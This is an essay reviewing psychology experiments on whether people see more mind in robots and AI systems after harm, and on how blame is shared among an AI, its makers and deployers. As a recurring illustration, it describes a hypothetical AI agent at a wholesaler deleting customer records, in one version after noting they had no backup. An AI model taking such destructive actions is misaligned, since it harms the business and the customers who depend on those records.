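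In Morewedge's version, participants more often judged that their partner was a human rather than a computer after an unusually unfavourable offer than after an unusually favourable one. Their expectations of human partners could explain this, because a human proposer keeps whatever the responder doesn't get, and few people give most of the money away. Morewedge ran the game again with human partners who had no financial stake in it, and the result was the same. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because participants might still expect a human with nothing to gain to be spiteful.

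In two further experiments, participants judged whether another participant, who was impartial, had influenced a gamble. They were most likely to think so after a loss, even though they knew losses and wins were equally probable. Morewedge calls this tendency to see an outside agent behind bad events the negative agency bias.

Losses were as likely as wins, so participants weren't simply reacting to a rarer outcome. But they might still have believed that people who interfere usually cause losses. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone interfered, and that people who interfere cause a loss 70 per cent of the time. Without interference, a loss happens half the time. After a loss, the participant should put the chance of interference at (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 38 per cent. After a win, it should be about 20 per cent. This participant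 shows the negative agency bias without wanting to blame anyone, although they would have to doubt that the other person was really impartial.

The ultimatum game result is also weaker evidence about machines than it seems. Participants who received a bad offer became more inclined to think they were playing against a person, not that a computer had a mind. If people react to AI incidents in the same way, they would suspect that a person was secretly responsible, such as an employee who tampered with the system, and would blame the system less.

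### Infants and the mechanical claw

Researchers often explain the adult bias as self-protection, since people who have lost something may prefer to blame someone else. In *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) looked for the same bias in six-month-olds, who are unlikely to be motivated by self-protection.

Forty infants watched a toy horse struggle to lift the lid of a clear box with a toy inside. On the fifth attempt, half the infants saw a mechanical claw help the horse open the box, and the other half saw it push the lid shut. The infants then watched the same claw reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a ball or a bear, until most infants lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions, and the claw either took the other toy from the old position or followed the original toy to its new position.

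This last step tests whether the infants think the claw has a goal. When a human hand reaches, infants look longer if it takes a different toy than if it takes the same toy by a different path, which suggests that they saw the original toy as its goal. They don't normally react this way to a claw. But of the 20 infants who had seen the claw shut the box, 16 looked longer when it took the new toy than when it took the old one. Across all 20, the average looking times were 4.95 seconds for the new toy and 3.99 for the old one. Of the 20 who had seen the claw open the box, only 9 looked longer when it took the new toy.

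The slam of the lid might have caught the infants' attention, so Hamlin and Baron repeated the experiment with 40 other infants and replaced the horse with a third claw, which fumbled with the lid in the same way. This time 11 of 20 infants looked longer at the new toy after the claw shut the box, and 9 of 20 after it opened the box, so the infants showed no sign of seeing a goal in either case. Hamlin and Baron interpret this to mean that shutting the box matters only if it frustrates someone who wants it open.

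A deliberate wish to blame is a poor explanation for these results. Hamlin and Baron point out that self-protective reasoning presumably requires a sense of self and a desire to save face, which six-month-olds may not have. The infants are also unlikely to have learned the bias from experience, because most of what adults do to babies is helpful. However, Alicke's culpable control model requires only a quick negative reaction, not a deliberate wish. Hamlin and Baron think the infants evaluated the claw negatively before they treated it as an agent, and this reaction could have changed how they understood its reaching.

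The evidence is also fragile. Hamlin and Baron first tested 16 infants in each group and found a significant effect in one group and a marginal difference between the two. They then added four infants to each group, which increases the risk of a false positive. The test of whether the pattern differed between the horse and claw experiments gave a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The infants also attributed only a goal to the claw. Expecting it to go for the ball is much less than crediting it with planning or self-control.

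### Floods, pigs and God

Dyadic completion is the idea that people who see a victim infer an agent. It would explain why both adults and infants look for an agent behind a bad outcome, and Gray and colleagues count Morewedge's result as an example of this inference. They argue that people also make the reverse inference, expecting to find suffering when they see a wrongdoer. In one experiment they cite, participants felt more pain from electric shocks that someone gave them on purpose than from accidental shocks of the same voltage.

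They argue that if no human fits the role of the agent, people may cast something else in it. Courts in medieval France sometimes tried animals, and one convicted and hanged a pig that people had found next to a dead child. The court treated the pig as something that could be guilty, though it didn't necessarily invent a cause, since the pig may well have killed the child.

People more often attribute such harm to God. Scientific American's *God's in Mississippi, where the gettin' is good* describes a test of this by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. In their story, a family is having a picnic in a valley when the water suddenly rises. In one version, a jealous dam worker upstream caused the flood, while the other mentions no human cause. In each version, either the whole family drowns or the flood only ruins their lunch. Participants attributed the flood to God more often when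 the family drowned and there was no dam worker to blame.

Gray and Wegner also found that belief in God is stronger in American states with more suffering, which they measured with an index that included infant mortality, cancer deaths and violent crime. The correlation remained after they controlled for income and education. But states differ in many other ways, and people who suffer may turn to God for comfort. Gray and Wegner accept that people can see God as both the cause of hardship and a comfort in it. The flood story is better evidence because the researchers themselves varied what happened to the victims and whether there was a culprit.

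It isn't clear that a wish to blame explains the answers about the flood. Gray and Wegner suggest that people look for another agent to give the event meaning and to feel some control over it. A need for control is different from a need for someone to blame, and the evidence for its role has weakened. An influential experiment found that people believe more strongly in a controlling God after a threat to their sense of control, but a direct replication with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States found no such increase.

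Believers also think that God has a mind before they hear about any flood. The story changes what they think God did, whereas someone who sees a mind in the wholesaler's AI agent after it deletes the customer records has changed their view of what the agent is. The dam worker's role is more relevant to AI. Jackson and Gray argue in *When a Good God Makes Bad People* that human action makes people less likely to infer that God was involved. An AI incident nearly always involves a developer, a deployer and a user, any of whom could have the same effect as the dam worker. If this is right, people should be less inclined to see the system as a responsible agent when one of these people is clearly at fault.

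The dyadic account also predicts which kind of mind people will see. According to Gray and colleagues, people tend to treat others as either agents or victims but not both, a tendency the researchers call moral typecasting. For example, people think heroes and villains feel less pain from injuries than others do, and wrongdoers escape blame more effectively by presenting themselves as victims than by pointing to their good deeds. An AI system should therefore seem to have more agency and, if anything, less experience when it causes harm, and more experience when it suffers harm. Researchers who average agency and experience into a single score could miss both changes.

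### The robot that someone stabbed

The best-known experiments on harm and robots are in *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013). In four of the five, participants read about something without consciousness and then rated its mind. They attributed more mind to a patient in a permanent vegetative state if a nurse had deliberately cut off the patient's food than if the nurse had done the job properly. They also attributed more mind to a corpse if a mortician had violated it, according to Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*. The robot they read about was George, a "highly complex social robot" whose caretaker stabbed its sensors with a scalpel.

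The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants read about a woman called Sharon, and those who read that her boss had physically abused her attributed less mind and less ability to feel pain to her than did those who read that the boss had behaved normally. Ward, Olsen and Wegner connect this to dehumanization, the denial of mental capacities to someone or something. They conclude that harm leads people to see more mind in victims who seem to have little or none, and less in victims who have one.

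In all these stories, participants rate the victim's mind, and they see more mind in George because someone stabs it. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that people see more mind in an AI system that causes harm, though they are easy to cite as if they did. Hamlin and Baron, for instance, suggest that the negative agency bias might explain why people attribute agency to robots and dead people after an assault. But that bias is about what causes a bad outcome, and the robots and dead people were the targets. To study harmful AI, the researchers would have needed stories in which George harms someone.

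A wish to blame the human caretaker could still have led participants to attribute more mind to George, the robot. Stabbing a machine that feels nothing is mostly damage to property, so someone who wants to condemn the caretaker has a reason to think that George can suffer. But *The Harm-Made Mind* doesn't separate this motive from dyadic completion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants also credited the victims with self-control and the ability to plan. Moral typecasting predicts instead that victims should seem to have less agency.

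### How well does the effect replicate?

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ran two preregistered replications of the George experiment, with 429 and 677 participants. They suspected that the original description, which gave George "surprising emotional capabilities", had exaggerated the effect, so half the participants read about a robot that could detect and show emotions, and half about one that couldn't. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

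| Robot | Pain, harmed | Pain, unharmed | Overall mind, harmed | Overall mind, unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows emotions, first experiment | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| No emotions, first experiment | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Shows emotions, second experiment | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| No emotions, second experiment | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Harm raised the pain ratings by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second, or roughly 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations. The smallest effect in the original paper was 0.38. Most participants still disagreed that the robot could feel pain. Describing the robot as able to show emotions raised the ratings much more, by about 0.8 and 1.0 points, but Wieringa and colleagues found no good evidence that this description strengthened the effect of harm.

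The original study's pain result replicated, but its broader claim that harm leads people to attribute more mind overall did not. In the larger experiment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in overall mind attribution ran from −0.17 to 0.15 points, so any average increase is probably very small.

Wieringa and colleagues interpret their data differently. In their mediation analysis, harm increased mind attribution by increasing perceived pain, but reduced it once they held pain ratings constant. They suggest that people both humanize the stabbed robot and dehumanize it, perhaps to justify the harm. However, the negative effect may be a product of the analysis. A participant who rates a stabbed robot's pain at 2 might have rated an unharmed robot's at only 1, and so may generally see less mind in robots than someone who rated an unharmed robot's pain at 2. Comparing these two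 participants would make harm seem to reduce mind attribution even if it changed only the pain rating.

*Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) used pictures instead of text. Each of the 253 participants saw either a human or a robotic avatar, with or without a burn on its face, and a hand that either pointed a taser at the avatar or offered it a flower. Participants then rated the avatar's experience but not its agency, because Küster and Swiderska considered agency a property of the one who acts.

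The burn increased the mind ratings. Based on averages of the published means, the robot's score rose from about 2.1 to 2.4 out of 7 and the human's from about 4.1 to 4.9, although the difference between these increases wasn't statistically significant. Küster and Swiderska had expected the injured human to be rated as having less mind, as Sharon was, but found no sign of that. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower also made no significant difference to the ratings, although participants judged the taser much more wrong.

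If participants had seen more mind in the avatar in order to condemn its attacker, the taser should have had more effect than the flower. Participants may instead have taken the burn as information about the avatar, since a face that can burn looks more like living tissue, and people may feel more empathy for it. Dyadic completion, which allows for a kind agent as well as a cruel one, could also explain the result, but Küster and Swiderska had no picture of an avatar without a hand, so they couldn't test whether an agent was necessary.

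People can also see a mind in a robot when there is no harm. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe and colleagues, 2017) reports that people saw more mind in a robot when they imagined helping it. Nobody in that situation deserves blame, so the wish to blame can't explain every case where people see a mind in a robot that someone acts on.

### Unpredictable machines

People may also see a mind in a machine simply because they can't predict what it will do. This idea comes from a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues about why people anthropomorphize, or attribute human characteristics to things that aren't human. One of the theory's three factors is effectance motivation, the desire to understand and predict the things one deals with. Treating an erratic machine as though it wants something may help a user guess what it will do next, which isn't necessary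 when a machine does the same thing every time.

In one study, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues gave participants descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. Participants anthropomorphized the unpredictable gadgets significantly more, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. The effect didn't require the gadgets to injure anyone. However, unpredictable gadgets are usually also worse, and participants may have imagined how annoying they would be to own.

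Epley's example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* has the same ambiguity. When a car won't start, he says, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it." The car is both unpredictable and unhelpful, so we can't tell which of these leads the driver to see a mind in it. Epley describes the driver seeing a mind in the car before getting angry at it, whereas under the motivated blame hypothesis, the wish to blame comes first.

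The two explanations are hard to separate partly because both predict higher ratings of the same dimension of mind, agency, after an AI system does something unexpected and harmful. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, proposed that a wish to predict something makes people focus on its agency, while a wish for company makes them focus on its experience. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* similarly argues that an unpredictable robot should seem more autonomous, and that people should then attribute other human qualities to it because autonomy is characteristic of humans. Someone who wants to blame an AI system also needs it to have agency, since a system that can plan and control itself is easier to blame than one that can only feel.

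Unpredictability can't fully explain Morewedge's results, because his participants reacted differently to unusually good and unusually bad offers, and to wins and losses with the same odds. But they were deciding whether a human had been involved, not whether a machine had a mind. Unpredictability is therefore the better-supported explanation for why people see a mind in the machine itself, while the effect of bad outcomes is clearer when people suspect that someone else caused them.

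A study could use the wholesaler's agent to test the two explanations against each other. In one version, the agent deletes any folder that looks like a duplicate, as its documentation warns, and the customer records are lost. In another, it unexpectedly finds and restores a folder that everyone thought was gone. The surprising rescue should increase mind attribution more if unpredictability leads people to see a mind, while the predictable deletion should have the larger effect if the wish to blame does. The warning would complicate the comparison, though, because participants who read it might blame the wholesaler for ignoring it.

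## Do people see more mind in an AI system because it did harm?

In *The Harm-Made Mind* and its replications, the robot was the victim. Other researchers later made a robot the wrongdoer. By then, psychologists had one theory predicting that a harmful robot would seem to have more of a mind than a harmless one, and another predicting that it would seem to have less.

### More mind or less?

*Holding Robots Responsible* (Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, 2019) predicted that the more damage robots cause, the more they will seem to have intentions, and that people will therefore hold them more responsible. The argument applies dyadic completion to machines. If people can't find a person to hold responsible for suffering, they hold something else responsible, such as a corporation, and infer that it can have intentions.

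The prediction combines two claims, that harm leads people to see more mind and that seeing a mind increases blame. Bigman and colleagues had no robot data of their own and argued from earlier research on how people react to harm. They expected people to attribute only a limited kind of intention to robots, the belief that an action will have a certain outcome, and not desires. Their reasoning applies when people can't find a person to hold responsible, which is probably rare after an AI incident.

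Research on dehumanization predicts the opposite. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) reports six studies, none of them about robots. In the first, 60 Americans read about a young man named John, who either mugs people at night, works in retail, or spends his nights giving people food and shelter. They then rated him on seven capacities related to agency, using scales from 1 to 7. The mugger averaged 3.35, the retail worker 5.06 and the charitable John 5.95. In a later study, a teacher scored 5.86, a man who stole his friends' and family's investments 4.14, and a man who tried to hijack a bus 3.60.

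These results count against moral typecasting, which implies that wrongdoers should seem to have more agency. But three of the seven questions asked whether John can tell right from wrong, understand how others feel and restrain himself. Someone who rates a habitual mugger low on these may just be describing a bad character, and may still think he plans well and has a good memory. An average of all seven answers can't separate a low opinion of his character from a low opinion of his other abilities.

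Participants might also see less mind in anyone they dislike. Khamitov and colleagues tried to rule this out with stories about two versions of a man called David. One was a witty, playful vegetarian who secretly put very hot sauce in other people's hamburgers, and the other was annoying but volunteered at an animal shelter. Participants rated the prankster lower on agency (4.44 against 5.29), but they also liked him less, so the stories only partly separated harm from dislike. A statistical analysis did favour harm over dislike as the explanation.

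The study closest to AI was about a cigarette company, since people can also doubt whether a company has a mind. The company's agency score was 4.79 when its cigarettes caused much less disease than normal ones, 4.03 when they caused much more, and 4.19 when the description didn't mention how harmful they were. So people saw more agency in the company when its cigarettes were less harmful than normal, perhaps because making a safer cigarette takes some skill. More harmful cigarettes lowered the score little, if at all, since the last two scores didn't differ reliably.

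### Robots that attack an elderly man

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) tested both predictions on robots. In each of three experiments, participants rated a robot's agency and experience on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated its consciousness (its awareness of itself and its surroundings) and how intentional its behaviour was.

In the first experiment, 125 participants read about a caregiver robot and an elderly man who trips while walking. The robot attacks him in one version and fails to support him in the other. Participants attributed less agency and less consciousness to the robot that attacked. The difference in agency was about 0.47 standard deviations (calculated from the published test result). Ratings of experience didn't differ reliably between the two versions.

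Swiderska and Küster call these two versions intentional and accidental harm, but the participants didn't see them that way. On a scale where 7 meant "definitely intentional", they rated the attack 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40, which is not a reliable difference. Many of them probably thought the robot had malfunctioned. A care robot that attacks the man it is looking after is clearly not working properly, and it is reasonable to think such a robot is worse at planning and controlling its actions. Half the participants read a version that also described the robot's internal states, but this made no significant difference to the ratings.

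The second experiment used pictures, so participants had less to imagine. Each of the 112 participants saw a humanlike robot beside an elderly man who was about to fall. The malevolent robot attacked him with a club, the benevolent robot stretched out its arms towards him, and the third robot didn't respond. Participants rated the malevolent robot's behaviour as more intentional than the benevolent robot's (5.89 against 4.71), but credited it with less experience (2.67 against 3.39).

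The experience result is weaker evidence of dehumanization than it looks. The unresponsive robot scored only 2.42, so people attributed no less experience to the malevolent robot than to one that just stood there. The difference came from the benevolent robot's higher score, and Swiderska and Küster note that its face may have looked afraid for the falling man. That would give people a reason to think it could feel. The three robots didn't differ reliably in agency or consciousness, and the test that combined all the mind ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.070).

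In the third experiment, 129 participants watched an animation in which either a robot or a human kicked an elderly man in the back, or ran to him as he began to fall and knelt beside him. This time, participants rated the figure that kicked the man lower on every measure of mind than the figure that helped him, by about 0.9 standard deviations for agency, 0.8 for consciousness and 0.5 for experience. These differences were not significantly larger or smaller for the robot than for the human.

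| Experiment | Acts compared | How intentional the act seemed | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Attack or failure to help | 2.86 and 2.40, no reliable difference | Lower for the attack | No reliable difference |
| Pictures | Club or outstretched arms | 5.89 and 4.71 | No reliable difference | 2.67 and 3.39 |
| Animations, robot and human combined | Kick or coming to help | 6.30 and 4.52 | Lower for the kick | Lower for the kick |

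The animations had no neutral version, so the kick may have lowered the ratings or the rescue may have raised them. Khamitov and colleagues found that people see less agency in a human wrongdoer than in a neutral person. For robots, only the picture experiment included a neutral act for comparison, and it found no such drop.

Participants also gave the animated human and the animated robot nearly the same agency ratings, 4.50 and 4.35, whereas in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, an adult human scored far above every AI system. The people who watched the animations were probably rating the abilities each figure showed on screen, rather than what humans and robots can generally do. A figure that runs up and kicks someone shows less understanding and self-control than one that notices a fall and comes to help.

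None of the three experiments suggests that harmful behaviour makes people attribute more agency or experience to a robot. They are weaker evidence that it makes people attribute less of either, because most of the comparisons are between a harmful robot and a helpful one.

### Seeing more intention but less mind

People can see a robot's act as more deliberate while seeing the robot as having less of a mind, because judging that it intended one act differs from judging what it can do or feel in general. Khamitov and colleagues point out that a person can also do harm on impulse, with very little planning or restraint, and still mean to do it.

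The same piece of evidence can also push the two judgments in opposite directions. Suppose the log shows that the wholesaler's AI agent opened the folder, noted that the customer records in it had no backup, and deleted them anyway to free up space. After reading this log, even someone who felt no anger would reasonably be more sure that the agent deleted the records deliberately, but less sure that it understood why anyone keeps customer records.

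The higher intention ratings in the picture and animation experiments don't confirm the prediction that damage makes robots look more intentional, because the robots did different things. A raised club is direct evidence of what a robot is trying to do. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to keep the act the same and change only the damage.

The ratings also fit poorly with motivated blame. Someone who wants to blame the robot should be inclined to say that it knows right from wrong, which was one of the agency questions. Participants thought the attacks were very wrong, and Swiderska and Küster report that malevolent robots made them more uneasy than benevolent ones. Yet participants attributed no more agency to the malevolent robots in the picture experiment, and less in the other two.

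Motives could still play a role if opposing ones cancel out, as Khamitov and colleagues suggest they might. One is the motive behind moral disengagement, in which people deny someone's humanity so that they feel less guilty about punishing them. This would lower mind attribution. The other is a motive to emphasise a wrongdoer's agency, since the law is more lenient towards people who lack it. Khamitov and colleagues may be right, but a theory in which the wish to punish can raise perceived agency, lower it or leave it unchanged can be tested only if it specifies in advance when each will happen.

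### The same act with good or bad luck

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, varied the harm but kept the act the same. Their 513 participants read about a farming company, Shill & Co., whose potato fields are managed by "Jarvis". For some participants Jarvis was an employee, for others a subcontracting company, and for the rest a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser, and either knows or doesn't know that it pollutes the groundwater. If the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people suffer serious health problems, but if it is rainy, the fertiliser gets so diluted that nobody's health suffers.

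Participants rated how much they agreed that Jarvis "knew" it would pollute the groundwater and that it "wanted" to. Because Jarvis doesn't control the rain, higher ratings when the season was dry would mean that the harm itself had changed what people believed about its mind.

The outcome had no significant effect on either judgment, and its effect did not differ significantly between the human, the company and the robot. The result for desire is more useful, because the story told participants what Jarvis knew and left them little room to disagree. When the three kinds of agent are pooled, the published figures make it unlikely that harm raised the desire participants attributed to Jarvis by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Average agreement that Jarvis wanted to pollute was below the midpoint of the scale in every version.

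Stuart and Kneer even suggest that harm made people attribute less knowledge to the robot. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the human employee (p = 0.027). When nobody fell ill, the difference was not significant. But a significant difference in one case and not the other doesn't establish that the two cases differ. A direct test of whether they differ gave p = 0.102, which is at best weak evidence that harm reduced the knowledge people attributed to the robot.

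This is the strongest evidence against the prediction of Bigman and colleagues, because damage rose a great deal but the knowledge and desire that participants attributed to the robot did not. It doesn't completely refute the prediction, which depends on people being unable to find someone else to hold responsible. In this story, participants could hold Shill & Co. responsible. Stuart and Kneer also asked only about particular mental states, so they could have missed a change in participants' view of what the robot was capable of in general.

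The experiment also tested whether people use mental words loosely when they talk about machines. On a separate screen, participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, that it "knew" in quotation marks, that it had information to this effect, and that it was aware of it. If people were using "knew" loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They didn't, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

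That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could agree with both "knew" and "had information". Among those who read about the robot, answers to the versions with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.968, which suggests that many people treated them as the same question. Guglielmo and Malle got different results about the chairman's intentions when they made people choose among descriptions, and a similar choice might also change the results for robots.

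### Why would people blame a robot less after harm?

Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. For the human and the company, harm either increased blame or made no significant difference.

The drop was significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and nearly significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Neither result is strong evidence alone, but they come from separate groups of participants. Combining them in a standard way gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the drop probably isn't due to chance. Still, Stuart and Kneer describe the finding as surprising, and an unexpected result needs replication more than one that a theory predicted.

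The proposed explanation is that harm makes people look for a human who can take responsibility. Blaming the robot has no downside when nobody gets hurt, but when many people get ill, it might let the real culprit escape blame, so people are more reluctant to do it. If this is right, people should have blamed the farming company or the robot's makers more after a dry season, but the experiment didn't test this because participants rated only Jarvis.

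The explanation could also be wrong even if blame for the company did rise, because people blame a company more for a disaster than for a near miss whether or not they have a robot to excuse. A better test would add a version in which an inquiry has already found a manager at fault. Participants would then already have a culprit, and so less reason to excuse the robot. If blame for the robot still dropped, that would count against the explanation.

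A simpler possibility is that the outcome changes how people understand the question, rather than making them look for someone else to blame. After a disaster, asking how much blame someone "deserves" may bring to mind punishment and compensation, which a robot can't suffer or pay. When nothing bad has happened, the question can only be about whether the decision was poor, and a robot can make a poor decision as easily as a person. A separate question about punishment would help to tell the two explanations apart.

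Earlier evidence doesn't clearly support the effect either. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the amount of harm. In the fertiliser story, participants blamed the robot less than the human. This may be because they think of a self-driving car as the only driver, while a robot that manages potatoes for a farming company obviously has an employer.

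*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a 2024 study in the United States, Japan and Germany, also found that people discount a robot's responsibility. Participants judged an action about equally wrong whether a robot or a human pilot carried it out, but they held the robot pilot less responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Overall, they still rated the robot's responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't dismiss the idea that a robot is responsible. An inverse outcome effect would require the discount to grow as the harm gets worse, so a general discount for robots doesn't qualify as one.

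### Foreseen side effects

Experiments based on the side-effect effect test this differently. If harm makes machines seem to have intentions, people should judge a robot's side effects as they judged the chairman's in Knobe's study.

Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared a human, a humanoid robot with a roughly human shape, and an android meant to look like a real person. They found the side-effect effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more humanlike.

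The android result gives some support to the idea that a harmful outcome can make a machine's behaviour seem intentional. But harm alone can't be enough, because the effect didn't appear for the humanoid robot. One possible reason for the difference, based on Knobe and Pettit's account, is that people expect something that looks human to be reluctant to do harm but don't expect this of an obvious machine. Kegel and Ghanem used a mediation analysis to test existing explanations of the effect, and none accounted for the android result.

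*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with humans and robots. In the first set of stories, which described what the agent was thinking, participants followed the usual pattern when judging a human. They rated the human as more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, and the bad consequences as more intentional. They also rated the robot as more responsible for bad consequences, but rated good and bad consequences as equally intentional.

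People can hold a robot more responsible for harm without seeing the harm as more intentional. This contradicts the sequence that Bigman and colleagues proposed, in which damage first raises perceived intention and intention then raises responsibility. It is also a problem for the idea of motivated blame, because we would expect people who distort the facts to justify their blame to exaggerate the robot's intention too.

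The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states from the stories and clarified the question about moral responsibility. The asymmetry reversed, and participants now saw good consequences as more intentional than bad ones and gave more praise for them, for both humans and robots. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind.

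This reversal matters beyond robots because Knobe's chairman also reveals his attitude in the story. If a wish to blame produced the asymmetry, harm should still increase perceived intention when such remarks are removed, since the harm is just as bad. The reversal fits better with the idea that people infer intention from the thoughts the story gives its characters. However, the researchers changed both the descriptions and the responsibility question, so part of the shift could come from the clearer question. That seems less likely to have changed people's answers about intention, but a version that changed only the descriptions would settle it.

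Some evidence is consistent with an effect. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, a 2025 study, found that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in automatic brain responses. Its researchers warn that people who see robots as more intentional after associating them with negative actions may wrongly hold them morally responsible. But such information can describe a robot's character or history, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of harm. What people hear about a machine appears to matter a good deal, and in real incidents they often hear about the harm and the machine's supposed motives together.

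### Changing only the wish to punish

Khamitov and colleagues' last study comes closest to directly testing the effect of the wish to blame, although its wrongdoer is human. Its 114 participants imagined that John mugs either their own mother or a gang member, and that he does it either for fun or because he needs money for food. The mugging is the same whoever the victim is, but people should want to punish John more if he attacked their mother.

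The researchers asked participants how much they wanted to retaliate, take revenge and get even. The average was 5.33 out of 7 for those who imagined their mother as the victim and 3.34 for the others. Yet the victim's identity made no significant difference to how much agency participants attributed to John (p = 0.71), while his motive did. They rated his agency at 3.79 when he needed food and 3.26 when he robbed people for fun, as one would expect if people infer agency from how sensible an act seems.

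The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published result is compatible with a difference in agency of up to about 0.45 standard deviations. The free will effects that Clark, Winegard and Shariff reported are about 0.5 standard deviations for a particular wrongdoer and 0.26 for people in general. So the study counts against an effect of 0.5 but could easily have missed one of 0.26.

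The two muggings also differed slightly in other ways. One story says John mugs "another gang-member", which implies he belongs to a gang himself. Participants also thought mugging one's mother was less rational than mugging a gang member, with average ratings of 1.51 and 2.00. If seeming irrational lowers perceived agency, this difference could have hidden a small rise caused by the wish to punish. Khamitov and colleagues accept that the null result needs replication.

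The wish to punish did affect a different measure. Participants who imagined their mother as the victim denied John more of his humanity (6.15 against 5.69, with higher scores meaning greater denial). This measure covers traits such as warmth, refinement and depth, so it is closer to a judgment of his character than of what he can do. If anything, the wish to punish made people think less of the wrongdoer. The measure would need rewriting for AI, because one of its questions is whether the person seemed "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

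Neither Swiderska and Küster nor Stuart and Kneer made a similar change for a machine. Swiderska and Küster varied what the robot did, Stuart and Kneer varied what happened as a result, and Kegel and Ghanem varied the side effect. Their results therefore bear directly on whether harm raises mind attribution to machines, but only indirectly on whether the wish to blame does. The mugging study would be easy to adapt. The wholesaler's agent could delete the same folder in the same way, with the records belonging either to a children's hospice or to a company that sends scam text messages. Who owns the records is not evidence of how well the agent can plan, so a difference in how much agency people attribute to it would be hard to explain without appealing to their motives.

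Most of the machines in these experiments were also fictional robots, and two of the studies, by Swiderska and Küster and by Stuart and Kneer, were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Current AI agents usually don't have bodies, and the people who judge them may have used similar systems at work. Such an agent may look less human than Kegel and Ghanem's humanoid robot, for which they found no side-effect effect. But it can also explain in fluent English why it deleted the folder, and that explanation could include the kind of mental description that changed people's judgments in the 2025 experiments.

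## Does seeing a mind in an AI system shift blame onto it and off people?

The evidence that seeing a mind in an AI system increases the blame it gets is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces the blame people get. Much of this research grew out of a worry about scapegoating, but someone can blame a system more without blaming people less. Whether seeing a mind leads to blame is easier to test than motivated blame, because researchers can describe the system as more or less capable of thought while keeping the harm the same.

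### Giving an AI a name and a dog

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested both ideas in three studies. The first measured mind attribution without trying to change it. Each of 180 participants read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, a photo app labels a user's Black friends as gorillas. In another, an AI prioritises people of high social status for Covid-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's agency and experience on scales from 1 to 7. They also divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

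On average, participants gave the AI about 8 per cent of the blame, the programmer 40, the company 35 and the government 17. For each extra point of mind that participants attributed to the AI, its share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points lower. The programmer's and the government's shares did not fall reliably. These are correlations, so they don't show which judgment came first.

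Joo then ran two experiments that changed how the AI was presented. In one, 163 participants read about the vaccine system or about an AI that censored important news. Some read a version that gave the AI a name and a personal life. In that version, the vaccine system was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog, and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

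In the other experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that it was called Tony, played the guitar, had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. The participants divided 100 per cent of the blame, as in the correlational study, but could also assign some to the company's AI management team.

| Party | Fault from 1 to 7, plain AI | Fault from 1 to 7, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
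|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| AI management team | Not asked | Not asked | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

The humanlike descriptions raised mind attribution by 0.7 and 0.8 points, and participants blamed the humanlike AI more in both experiments. Joo assigned the descriptions at random, so they probably caused the extra blame. It is less certain that they did so by making people see a mind. Giving the AI a name and a dog also made it a character, which may have led participants to pay more attention to its part in the story. Joo ruled out liking and trust as explanations, since participants liked and trusted Tay no more or less than the nameless system.

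Blame for the company fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company slightly more if the AI was humanlike, but the difference was not statistically significant.

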